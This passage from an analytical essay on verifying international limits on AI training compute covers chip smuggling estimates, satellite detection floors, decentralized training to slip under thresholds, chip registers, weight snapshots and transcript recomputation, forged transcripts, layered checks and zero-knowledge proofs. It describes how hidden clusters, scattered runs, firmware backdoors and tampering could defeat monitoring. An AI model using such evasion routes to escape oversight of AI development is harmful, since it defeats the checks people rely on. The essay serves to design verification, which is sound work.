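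Customs records provide a cruder check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries often record the same trade differently, so the gap proves nothing by itself, but investigators can use it to decide where to look.

The Chinese government may be able to locate many of the smuggled chips. Selling them is legal inside China, and many probably run in ordinary data centers that Beijing could declare under a treaty. It might choose not to declare them all, because a full declaration would show Washington how many chips had evaded its export controls, and withholding some would give China a secret reserve.

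Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the chips that are still missing, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They use that number as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Nobody has done this tracing, so the number rests on a guess about how many chips investigators could find.

### Searching for facilities nobody declared

A data center turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, so cooling equipment is the best sign to look for in satellite images. Epoch AI's mapping project finds candidates through news reports and existing databases, then confirms them with permits, company documents and satellite images. TechSpot reports that Epoch's researchers could see gas turbines that xAI had installed across the state line in Mississippi to power its Colossus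 2 site near Memphis. They also had Elon Musk's public statement that 110,000 chips were running there, which they would not have for an undeclared site.

The main evidence on how small a data center satellites can find comes from a program by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer that sorts satellite images into data centers and other buildings. It recognized every data center in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

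Data centers plausibly become easier to spot at around 10 megawatts because of how they are cooled. Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States they are common on very large buildings, but only 3 percent of buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have them. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small looks odd. A site a tenth of that size can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

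The table lists the estimates Koopmanschap and Barten collected and how much training each site could do. The training amounts are calculated at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each H100, the practical speed used earlier.

| H100s at the site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centers of at least this power worldwide | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
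| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | 3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 3 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 |

The counts of data centers come from a 2023 study and are probably too low. They also leave out other sites with similar electricity use. An electricity company can detect a data center's steady demand, which barely falls at night, but demand from aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines looks much the same. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone. Anyone looking for a 100-kilowatt data center would have to distinguish it from millions of shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges.

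Power records are most useful alongside images, because a building that looks ordinary may draw a surprising amount of electricity. But a verifier needs the electricity company's cooperation to see the records, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in them. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, if the country's government lets them fly over. Ground sensors that detect vibration from machinery could confirm a suspected site, even one underground, but the verifier has to know roughly where to put them.

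People may notice what instruments miss. Suppose that each of n employees at a secret site has an independent chance p of reporting it in a given year. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − p)^n.

If each employee independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing a secret site in a given year, a site with 50 employees has a 61 percent chance of staying secret for the year, and one with 500 has less than a 1 percent chance. The assumption of independence is the weak part of this calculation, because a government can lower every employee's chance of talking at once by picking loyal staff and punishing informers. Rewards could raise that chance, at least in market economies. Rahman cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their reports lead to. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate, would offer similar rewards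 for reporting chip smuggling.

Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites at short notice. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. At that rate, inspectors would need more than 55 years to visit a thousand suspicious buildings, so the earlier methods have to rule out most of them first.

### How much training fits below the detection floor

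Ten thousand H100s would take about three days to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, a month to reach Al Ramiah's limit of 10^25, nine and a half months to reach California's disclosure threshold of 10^26, and about eight years to reach Miotti and Aguirre's limit of 10^27. At present, a satellite search could therefore do a lot to support a ban at 10^27, but almost nothing to support one at 10^24 or 10^25. To be sure that nobody could break the 10^24 limit within a year, inspectors would have to find every group of about 80 H100s, which is less than a container's worth. Scher and colleagues would require owners to register anything larger than 16 H100s, but this wouldn't help inspectors find chips whose owners ignore the rule.

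The reassuring result for the higher limit is temporary. Training methods keep improving and newer chips do more work per watt, so a data center just under the 10-megawatt floor can do more training every year.

It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A site at the top of that range would pass 10^27 FLOP in nine and a half months.

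The 10-megawatt floor rests on one analysis of open sources, as its authors stress. The analysis shows that satellites can find sites of this size, but it doesn't establish that smaller ones are undetectable. The four missed sites are a very small sample. A program that found small sites 30 percent of the time would still miss four in a row about a quarter of the time. Intelligence agencies may also have much better methods and would have no reason to publish them. There is even less evidence on concealment, as the two researchers acknowledge.

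A program that recognizes every large data center may also flag many factories, and a human would have to check each flagged building. The published result leaves the number of false alarms unclear.

### Plan A's 99 percent

Plan A is more optimistic. It argues that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centers that governments could declare, and that a covert project using the rest couldn't keep pace with open projects.

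The 99 percent figure could well be right about where the chips are today, since five companies own most of them and frontier developers prefer large sites. But public evidence can't confirm it. Epoch AI has located only 15 percent, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that the many data centers under 100 megawatts "could add up to significant levels of AI compute."

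The one percent figure is an optimistic forecast of what governments would declare. One percent of the world's stock is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling is right, China would have to declare, or inspectors would have to find, about 70 percent of its smuggled chips, even if every other owner declared everything. At the upper estimate of 1.6 million, the share would be almost 90 percent. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to the plan calling such a system trustless, because each side has to rely on the other's first declaration. He is right about that, although later discoveries would test the declaration, since an undeclared site found in the second year would discredit the whole list.

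The claim about keeping pace is better supported. If tracking works, the hidden stock of chips can't grow. If the declared stock doubled every year, a hidden 1 percent would shrink to about an eighth of a percent in three years, and some of the hidden chips would wear out. A covert project would fall steadily behind open projects that keep advancing.

But a covert project could fall behind the open ones and still break every limit that anyone has proposed. Two hundred thousand H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, and could repeat the estimated training of GPT-5 in under ten days. While the open projects aren't advancing, as is the case for part of Plan A, even a slower covert project could catch up. How long that takes depends on what it has besides chips.

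Plan A would also have developers publish their research, which a covert project could read. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects that the American and Chinese governments could build secret projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders have. The 1 percent of chips is most worrying if one government holds nearly all of it, and would be close to harmless if spread among hundreds of small owners who don't know one another.

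### Training spread over distant sites

The search described so far is for a single building. Developers normally keep their chips together because the chips exchange so much data during training, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange much less. Companies have legitimate reasons to want this, since a single location may not have enough electricity, and Google is among those working on it. Linking several large, declared data centers makes little difference to a verifier who already knows about each one, but a run divided among many sites that are each too small to notice would be difficult to detect.

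In his May 2026 paper on the subject, Rahman asked whether a well-funded developer could exceed the proposed thresholds that way. He assumed that no site would have more computing power than 16 H100s, that ordinary internet connections would link them, and that the authorities would be actively looking. The developer had up to two years. He built a simulator from the results of published experiments, and it discounts the computation twice:

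useful FLOP = FLOP performed × η × χ.

The factor η is the share left after the losses from splitting up the work. The factor χ is a further penalty, applied because small sites force the developer to train a smaller model for longer than is ideal. Rahman counts a threshold as passed if the total exceeds it after discounting by η alone.

| Threshold passed | Cost of the hardware | Size of an ordinary run that gives an equally good model |
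|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP (European Union) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

These figures are a serious problem for the low limit, because a small company could afford to break it. At the high end, an evader would spend $3.8 billion on a model that an ordinary training run of about GPT-4's size could have matched. Rahman thinks the second discount is somewhat too harsh, since developers often train smaller models for longer anyway to save money when serving customers. Other assumptions, such as an unlimited supply of good training data, favor the evader.

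The decentralized training runs done so far are much smaller than the simulated ones. The largest published run that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of Scher's limit and less than 1 percent of the estimate for GPT-5. Alexander puts the largest successful decentralized run at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, presumably with a newer and larger frontier in mind. Decentralized runs are growing, though. Covenant-72B has more than 70 times as many weights as the models in the experiments that Seferis and Fist considered. Rahman fitted his main efficiency factors to models of up to 16 billion weights, trained in at most 16 parallel copies, and his largest cases assume up to 250 times as many copies. He regards the general finding as robust and the exact numbers above 10^26 FLOP as quite uncertain.

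Spreading out a training run hides the buildings but requires more chips, because much of the work is wasted. Rahman's 10^26 FLOP case takes about 75,000 H100s at thousands of sites. Someone has to buy that hardware, and a large workforce has to install and repair it, so he puts chip tracking and whistleblowers ahead of any search for facilities. A chip register that also limited memory per site would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP run by about half. Rahman rates both a whistleblower program and a chip register with location checks as highly effective against companies. Against governments, he rates the register as moderately effective and the whistleblower program as weak.

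Unfortunately, 75,000 H100s are only about 0.4 percent of the world's stock, well under the 1 percent expected to go uncounted under Plan A. A government that had kept back that many chips could use them in one concealed site or in thousands of small ones, so an accurate original count matters more than good satellites.

### Does registering chips mean mass surveillance?

Several critics of Plan A said that knowing the location of every AI chip would require a global surveillance state. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that the United States already has similar rules for controlled substances such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and the pharmacies that buy from them register with the government and submit to inspections. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but they haven't taken away anyone's liberty. He expects chips to be easier to regulate,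 since there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the cost of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year.

Ordinary people would need no license for a phone or laptop. Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which nobody could do in secret. At current growth rates, Alexander expects production of consumer devices to reach twice its present level in the mid-2030s. If production were approaching that level, governments might cap it or require chips that can't train AI. He also concedes that the plan's ban on training new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is a real loss of freedom.

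The comparison works well for factories and large data centers, but less well further down the chain, where the pharmacy rules are themselves fairly intrusive. Every sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors across the state can read. Alexander also distinguishes the direct burden of a rule from the burden of enforcing it, as when the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and searches in the street. Chip rules could come to resemble either the pharmacy rules or the cocaine ban, depending on the threshold. A 10^27 FLOP limit mostly concerns companies that own buildings full of $40,000 chips. To enforce a 10^24 limit against people determined to break it, officials would have to look for rooms with 80 chips, which means examining the electricity use of ordinary businesses and paying people to inform on their employers.

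The most intrusive measures are mostly poor. Rahman rejected having internet providers watch for the traffic of a distributed training run because that traffic is too easy to mistake for normal use. He also rejected limiting connection speeds for everyone, which would burden the whole population and do little against a government. The register he prefers would not cover typical research workstations or standard eight-chip servers.

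Foreign control is a separate objection to Plan A. The chips in registered data centers would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China stop their work at any time. The pharmacy comparison doesn't answer this objection, because no drug regulator has ever asked a country to let a rival shut down its pharmacies.

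## Checking a declared training run

With a complete chip register, a verifier would know where the chips are but not what they are running. A permitted run and a forbidden one can use the same building, chips and amount of electricity, and differ only in code and data. The operator therefore has to declare what it trained, and the verifier needs a way to detect a false declaration without learning the operator's trade secrets.

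*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave the first detailed design. Shavit assumed that an operator would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply, so it would let inspectors in and hand over records. Refusing would count against it, as in a financial audit. If the scheme worked, the verifier could learn not only the number of FLOP but also whether the training data contained code for cyberattacks, how much of the training was reinforcement learning, and how well the finished model does on an agreed test.

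### From a chip's memory to a training transcript

A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights among many. During training, each chip holds an up-to-date piece of the model, usually millions or billions of numbers. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) pauses the chip at random moments and saves a copy of this piece, called a weight snapshot, to storage that the operator controls. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

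The firmware also computes a hash of the snapshot. A hash is a short string of digits that anyone can calculate from a file, but nobody can recover the file from it or, in practice, find a different file with the same hash. The firmware either stores the hash where the operator can't change it or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

A snapshot is good evidence because the weights at any moment are almost entirely determined by the starting values, the settings, and the data in the order the model received it. Even if each weight were rounded to a single bit, a piece of the snapshot could take far more than 2^1,000,000 values, so nobody will produce a particular set of values by accident.

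The operator keeps a training transcript. It contains the settings (including the code and the random seed), the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. At first the verifier receives only hashes of these.

Inspectors then pick chips at random from the register. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. An operator that doesn't want inspectors in its data center can remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site instead. For every hash the inspectors find, the operator has to produce the transcript of the run it came from.

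The verifier still has to find out whether that transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the run did, so the verifier recomputes a sample. It takes two neighboring checkpoints, W_i and W_(i+k), which are k training steps apart. Starting from the first, it applies the recorded data and settings for k steps and obtains its own version, W'_(i+k). The segment passes if

‖W_(i+k) − W'_(i+k)‖ < ε,

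where the bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights and ε is a small tolerance. Where a segment leads up to a snapshot, the recomputed weights must also contain the piece that the chip logged, to within the same tolerance. If 5 percent of a transcript's segments were false, a random sample of 45 would include at least one of them 90 percent of the time.

Shavit adapted this step from "proof of learning," a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for settling disputes over who trained a model. To protect the operator's secrets, he would do the recomputation on a small cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The operator loads the real data and weights there. The cluster checks them against the hashes, repeats the chosen segments, runs any tests the rules require, and outputs only a pass or a fail.

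### How many chips inspectors would have to examine

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, since one snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds such a snapshot. The chance that n chips all turn out clean is (1 − q)^n, so to catch the run with probability p, inspectors need

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

chips over the length of the run. Shavit spreads these over regular checks, which gives his formula for the number at each check:

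s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (T_m / T),

with q = [H / (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)).

The first part of q is the share of all chips that the run used. The second is the chance that one of those chips logged at least one snapshot between two checks.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect at each check | To be calculated |
| p | Wanted chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
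| H | Limit on the size of a run, in FLOP | 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 |
| a | FLOP that one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100 at its full rated speed) |
| C | Chips in the whole stock | 20 million |
| T | Length of the run in days | 365 |
| T_m | Days between checks | 30 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

With these values, a chip has a 95 percent chance of logging a snapshot between checks. Because the run lasts a year, the number of chips to inspect each year is log(1 − p) / log(1 − q). The stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is close to Epoch AI's count of the world total. The results below are calculated from Shavit's formula; he did not publish them. The last column also uses his assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

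| Limit | H100s needed to perform that much in a year | Chips inspected per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,170 | 15,300 | 15 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 317 | 153,000 | 153 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 1.5 million | 1,530 |

Twenty million H100s could perform about 6,300 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, and inspectors need about 2.4 chips for each run that the stock could perform. If the limit is ten times lower, the same stock could perform ten times as many runs.

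Shavit's own estimate for a run of about 10^25 FLOP was 232 inspectors. It is higher than 153 because he assumed 10 million chips that were each three times as fast as an H100, or 30 million H100-equivalents. He compared it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 active inspectors in 2021.

Some of the assumptions are optimistic. Raising the chance of detection from 90 to 99 percent doubles the number of inspections. The guarantee also covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because snapshots from the first H FLOP show nothing illegal. To catch every run that reaches the limit, the verifier must enter half the limit in the formula, which doubles the number of inspections again. Other assumptions favor the operator. Shavit assumes chips always run at their full rated speed, but at the more realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a run uses two and a half times as many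 chips, so inspectors need only 40 percent as many inspections. He also shows that a cheating operator gains almost nothing by using fewer chips for longer (less than a 5 percent reduction in the chance of detection) or more chips for a shorter time.

If the world's stock of chips doubled each year and better methods forced the limit down to a third of its level each year, the number of inspections would rise sixfold annually. Within two years, the number of inspectors needed would rise from 153 to about 5,500.

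A domestic regulator has a much easier job than an international verifier. Shavit calculates that 60 inspections a year would be enough to catch a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP at a company with 100,000 H100s. The worldwide figures are much larger because an international verifier has to treat all the chips as if they had one owner, since a government could make several companies each contribute a few chips to the same secret run.

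Staff numbers are therefore no obstacle to enforcing a limit of 10^26 or even 10^25 FLOP. At 10^24, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would have to examine almost 8 percent of the world's chips every year. These numbers cover only the handling of chips. Shavit expects the computing needed for recomputation to grow in proportion to the operator's total computing. If it took a thousandth of the original computing, the trusted clusters for a stock of 20 million H100s would need 20,000 H100s of their own.

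### Recomputation and forged transcripts

Repeating the same training steps doesn't give exactly the same weights. The chips add up long lists of numbers in an order that varies between runs, so the rounding errors differ and the weights drift apart. The tolerance ε has to be wide enough for honest operators to pass, which means a forger doesn't have to match the weights exactly either.

Engineers can force the chips to work in a fixed order, but this reduces performance. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports exact reproducibility for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, with an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 percent. For one common way of dividing a large model among chips, however, the available settings reduce the speed at which the chips exchange data by 64 to 89 percent. The three authors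 propose new software for that case but have not yet built it.

Forged transcripts are a harder problem. Jia and colleagues designed their method to defeat a thief who has the finished weights but doesn't know how the owner produced them. A cheating operator has the true transcript, and it might be willing to spend more on a convincing forgery than it spent on training. Other researchers soon published attacks on the original method. Shavit treats a reliable test for forgeries as an open problem.

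He does suggest ways to make forgery harder. The rules could require every run to start from weights that a known random generator produces from a short seed, so that an operator couldn't pass off the later part of a long run as a new, short one. The operator could also commit to its data and settings before training begins, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will log. The verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

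*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, adds more tests. For example, a verifier can check whether each checkpoint shows traces of the data recorded just before it, because models tend to memorize the data they saw most recently. Researchers have run only limited experiments on such tests, and nobody has proved that the tests would stop a new kind of forgery.

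Reinforcement learning undermines the better defenses. The model generates much of its own data during training, so the operator can't commit to that data beforehand or put it in a random order, both of which make forgery harder. This was a small gap in 2023, but developers now use reinforcement learning so heavily that a verifier has to close it.

Newer methods at least require less work. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a model's behavior during training with occasional demands to replay part of the run. They tested the method on language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights and found that it added little work for the developer. A verifier can also use it to determine whether a particular item was in the training data. The replays matter because, as *OVIG* (2026) points out in a review of such methods, a check of only the finished model's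 behavior can miss deviations in how the developer trained it. But Liu and Sharma mainly want scientists to be able to trust one another's published results. A government hiding a run has far more resources than a scientist exaggerating one, and the frontier models it would train are hundreds of times larger than those in the tests.

### Chips that nobody can vouch for

The scheme also depends on the chips logging their work accurately, and some wouldn't log it at all. Scientists use AI chips for climate models and other calculations that don't involve neural networks. Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to recognize training, so he would exempt some chips from logging, including some for teaching and small experiments. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the operator allows the verifier to monitor. Exempting 1 percent of the world's stock would leave 200,000 H100-equivalents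 unlogged, as many as Plan A would leave undeclared.

Baker and colleagues suggest two partial remedies, moving the other calculations to ordinary processors or checking them by recomputation too. Shavit suggests a third, wiring exempt chips together in ways that make large training runs impractical, although inspectors would need a way to confirm afterwards how the operator had connected them.

Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. An operator might be able to attach such a chip permanently to a host processor that has those features. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and others have since built or announced stronger protections, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the current and next generations would withstand a determined state. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost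 $120 billion. At that price, replacing 20 million would cost $600 billion.

Even a chip with good security features is vulnerable to an owner with unlimited physical access. Shavit accepts this and relies on inspectors to notice tampering, since most physical attacks damage the chip and tamper-evident packaging would make the damage harder to hide. Random sampling helps because the inspectors need to find only one altered chip from the run.

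The manufacturer that writes a chip's firmware could include a hidden way to switch off the logging, which would be much harder to find than an accidental flaw. This may be a minor concern when an American regulator is checking an American company, but it is a serious one between the United States and China, since the Americans would be relying on records from Huawei's chips and the Chinese on records from Nvidia's.

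Baker and colleagues describe how each side could check the other's hardware. Technicians would take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the result with a design the manufacturer had disclosed. This would be slow and expensive, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the manufacturer would reveal some of its most valuable secrets. The check also would not remove accidental weaknesses. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD security technologies, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification.

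### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues ask more generally what a verifier would have to establish to conclude that a country was complying. They reviewed earlier proposals, interviewed 18 experts and considered only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. They identified four claims to verify, two about the work the operator declares and two about work it might have left out, and Shavit's scheme addresses each of them.

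| Claim | Shavit's method |
|---|---|
| The operator did the declared work as described | Recomputing parts of the transcript |
| The declared work follows the rules | Testing the data and the model on a trusted cluster |
| Known data centers did no other large job | Inspecting snapshots from randomly chosen chips |
| There are no hidden data centers or scattered groups of chips | Keeping a chip register |

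A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If the verifier catches 99 percent of false transcripts but only half of hidden data centers, a cheat will build a hidden data center and have an even chance of success. Improving the transcript check would then help very little. At present, the fourth claim is probably the weakest for small data centers and the third for large ones.

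### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues want several independent ways to check each claim. They describe six "layers," each of which could in principle verify all four claims if fully developed.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Signed records of the work each chip did | Determined states can probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips or servers exchange | The fastest connections would need new hardware |
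| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, together with recomputation | Imprecise measurements |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from employees | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and slips | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check it |

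The first layer takes Shavit's idea further. Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved software, which could then issue a signed certificate for each job. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets a program process encrypted data that its user can't read. The UK AI Security Institute has already piloted a version of it with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The pilot is encouraging for honest partners, but it gives little evidence of how well the feature would hold up against a government.

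A verifier can avoid having to trust the AI chips by installing its own taps on the network cables between them. A single server's connection might carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only samples. Nobody yet knows how to tell from such samples whether a cluster ran only the declared job.

A more elaborate version, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, places an extra processor beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the processor would record the training and destroy its secret keys if someone broke in, but the design still needs research and development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes moving the tap to the line between a data center's clusters and the outside world. This needs far less equipment and no processor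 that both sides trust, but it leaves open how to verify that the declared work follows the rules.

Sensors would be used for a kind of bookkeeping, in which the declared work has to account for the hours that the chips were busy:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization).

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training software achieves. Suppose an operator declares a run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 40 percent utilization, which would take about 6.9 million chip-hours. If the power meters indicate 10 million, the other 3.1 million would be enough for a secret run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. But the operator could reply that its software reached only 28 percent utilization, which would account for nearly all the hours without a secret run. To check that claim, the verifier would need a good independent estimate of how efficient the software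 should have been.

With a 10 percent margin of error, an operator with a million H100s could hide the work of 100,000 of them, which is more than 10^27 FLOP in a year. Sensors can therefore show that most of a large stock of chips did what the operator declared, but they can't enforce any of the proposed limits on a single run.

The other three layers rely on people and would be ready sooner. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as data center staff. Under their plan, the operator would regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the verifier, where they could privately compare their employer's declarations with what they knew about their own work. All visits would be the same length, so the employer couldn't use the length to tell who had reported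 something. Sending everyone may be impractical, especially at larger companies, but sending only the most relevant staff could miss some people who know about a violation. All three layers weaken as AI systems take over engineering work, because fewer people need to know about a run.

The technical layers have received little money, given that a treaty might depend on them. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms after a 2025 announcement. They think a capable state could probably get around both the on-chip and off-chip layers until the research advances substantially.

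### When several layers are better than one

Suppose that three layers each miss 20 percent of violations. If their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.8 percent of violations (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all fail in exactly the same cases, together they still miss 20 percent, the same as one layer alone.

The truth would lie somewhere between, and a little dependence does a lot of damage. Say that in one case out of ten, a single cause defeats all three layers. Each may still miss 20 percent overall, but together they now miss about 10 percent, more than twelve times as many as if they were independent. (These are invented numbers, since nobody has measured the failure rate of any layer.)

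Some of the six layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" depend on the same people or equipment. Whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work rely on the same employees, so a government would weaken all three by assigning a secret run to thirty carefully chosen engineers. Network taps and analog sensors both send their data to computers that the verifier has to trust, and a flaw in those computers would affect both. An independent set would combine, for example, one layer that depends on chips, one on power readings and one on people.

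Someone who wants to defeat a technical check usually needs help from engineers who can alter chips, change a design or falsify sensor readings, and any of them might reveal the scheme. Baker and colleagues argue that the layers based on people therefore make the technical ones harder to cheat. If so, some combinations of layers could work better than we would expect if each layer failed independently, at least until AI systems can do the engineers' part of the cheating.

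### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could use one to prove that it had followed its declared training procedure while keeping the data and the model's weights and design secret. It could do so on its own hardware, without a trusted cluster.

Existing proof systems are far too slow to verify a frontier training run. The fastest one that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite takes up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed a single input correctly, and a frontier run involves millions of training steps on a much larger model. *OVIG* describes current proof systems as costly and hard to use for large models. Baker and colleagues earlier reported an estimate that proofs would add around 500,000 times the cost of the training.

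Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think their four-stage protocol can reduce the overhead to between 2 and 10 percent by proving only random samples of the work.

1. Before training, the operator publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and model design.
2. During training, the chips hash some of their intermediate results at every step, and the operator publishes those hashes too. A network tap separately hashes the data that passes between servers.
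3. Once the record is final, an auditor chooses steps at random. The operator repeats those steps on its own chips.
4. A special program confirms that the repeated numbers match the published hashes, checks a random sample of the arithmetic, and produces a proof for the auditor.

The tap is essential because without it, the operator could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. Ideally, the auditor should own the tap. A cheaper version uses network hardware with signed firmware, but this again requires trusting the manufacturer.

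For a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1-405B, the three authors project an extra cost of $2 million to $10 million, mostly to make the results exactly reproducible. This projection leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months, or by the middle of 2029, compared with six to ten years for specialized security chips. That estimate comes from the people proposing the project, who also list thirteen unsolved problems. The main engineering problem is matching the numbers inside a training step exactly to the data the tap captures from the cable.

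The first version would also leave out reinforcement learning, runs that span several data centers, and models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The authors defend starting with ordinary pre-training because every later model is built on it, and they expect to add the other cases without redesigning the protocol. Until then, the protocol may not apply to the runs that a verifier in 2029 would most want to check. A proof about a declared run also cannot rule out another run on undeclared chips.

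Plan A allows only a year or two to prepare its monitoring technology. A treaty on that schedule would have to start with physical inspections, recomputation on trusted clusters and interviews with staff, and add zero-knowledge proofs later if they work.

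## Telling training apart from serving users

A halt to large training runs doesn't have to close any data centers, because people could keep using existing models. But a verifier would have to confirm that a data center that claims to be serving customers isn't also training the next model on the same chips. Recomputing a training transcript only checks the run that the operator declared, so it wouldn't reveal an undeclared second job. Weight snapshots could reveal one, but only on chips with firmware that records them.

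The case for a long pause depends quite heavily on whether inspectors can tell training apart from serving users. The alternative is to switch the chips off, which would take products away from hundreds of millions of people and give every AI company a reason to fight the agreement.

### How the two kinds of work differ

The clearest difference is in the traffic between servers. In pre-training, many copies of the model run in parallel and exchange their proposed changes to the weights, called gradients, after every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculate this traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, each copy sends 1.34 terabytes per step and receives the same amount. If a step takes ten seconds, that is about 270 gigabytes a second in total. Copies that serve customers don't need to exchange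 anything with one another. A rack of 72 chips that each produce 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes per token, needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, nearly 200,000 times less.

The contents of memory differ too. A chip serving users holds fixed weights and temporary data from the conversations in progress. A chip used for training holds gradients, running averages of earlier gradients, and weights that change at every step.

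Power draw is a weaker signal. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, and it recognized training with 98.2 percent accuracy. That figure applies to honest operators, because the operator controls the software that reports the readings. A verifier could measure power and heat with its own sensors, but an operator can also change how much power its work draws.

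Reinforcement learning makes all of these signals harder to interpret, because chips generating attempts can look much like chips serving customers. But a model in reinforcement learning keeps changing, while a model that serves customers is a fixed file that the operator can register in advance. If a verifier could confirm that every output came from a registered model, that would be strong evidence against reinforcement learning on those chips, whatever the traffic looked like. The more demanding methods therefore try to establish which model produced an output.

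### Limiting the traffic between racks

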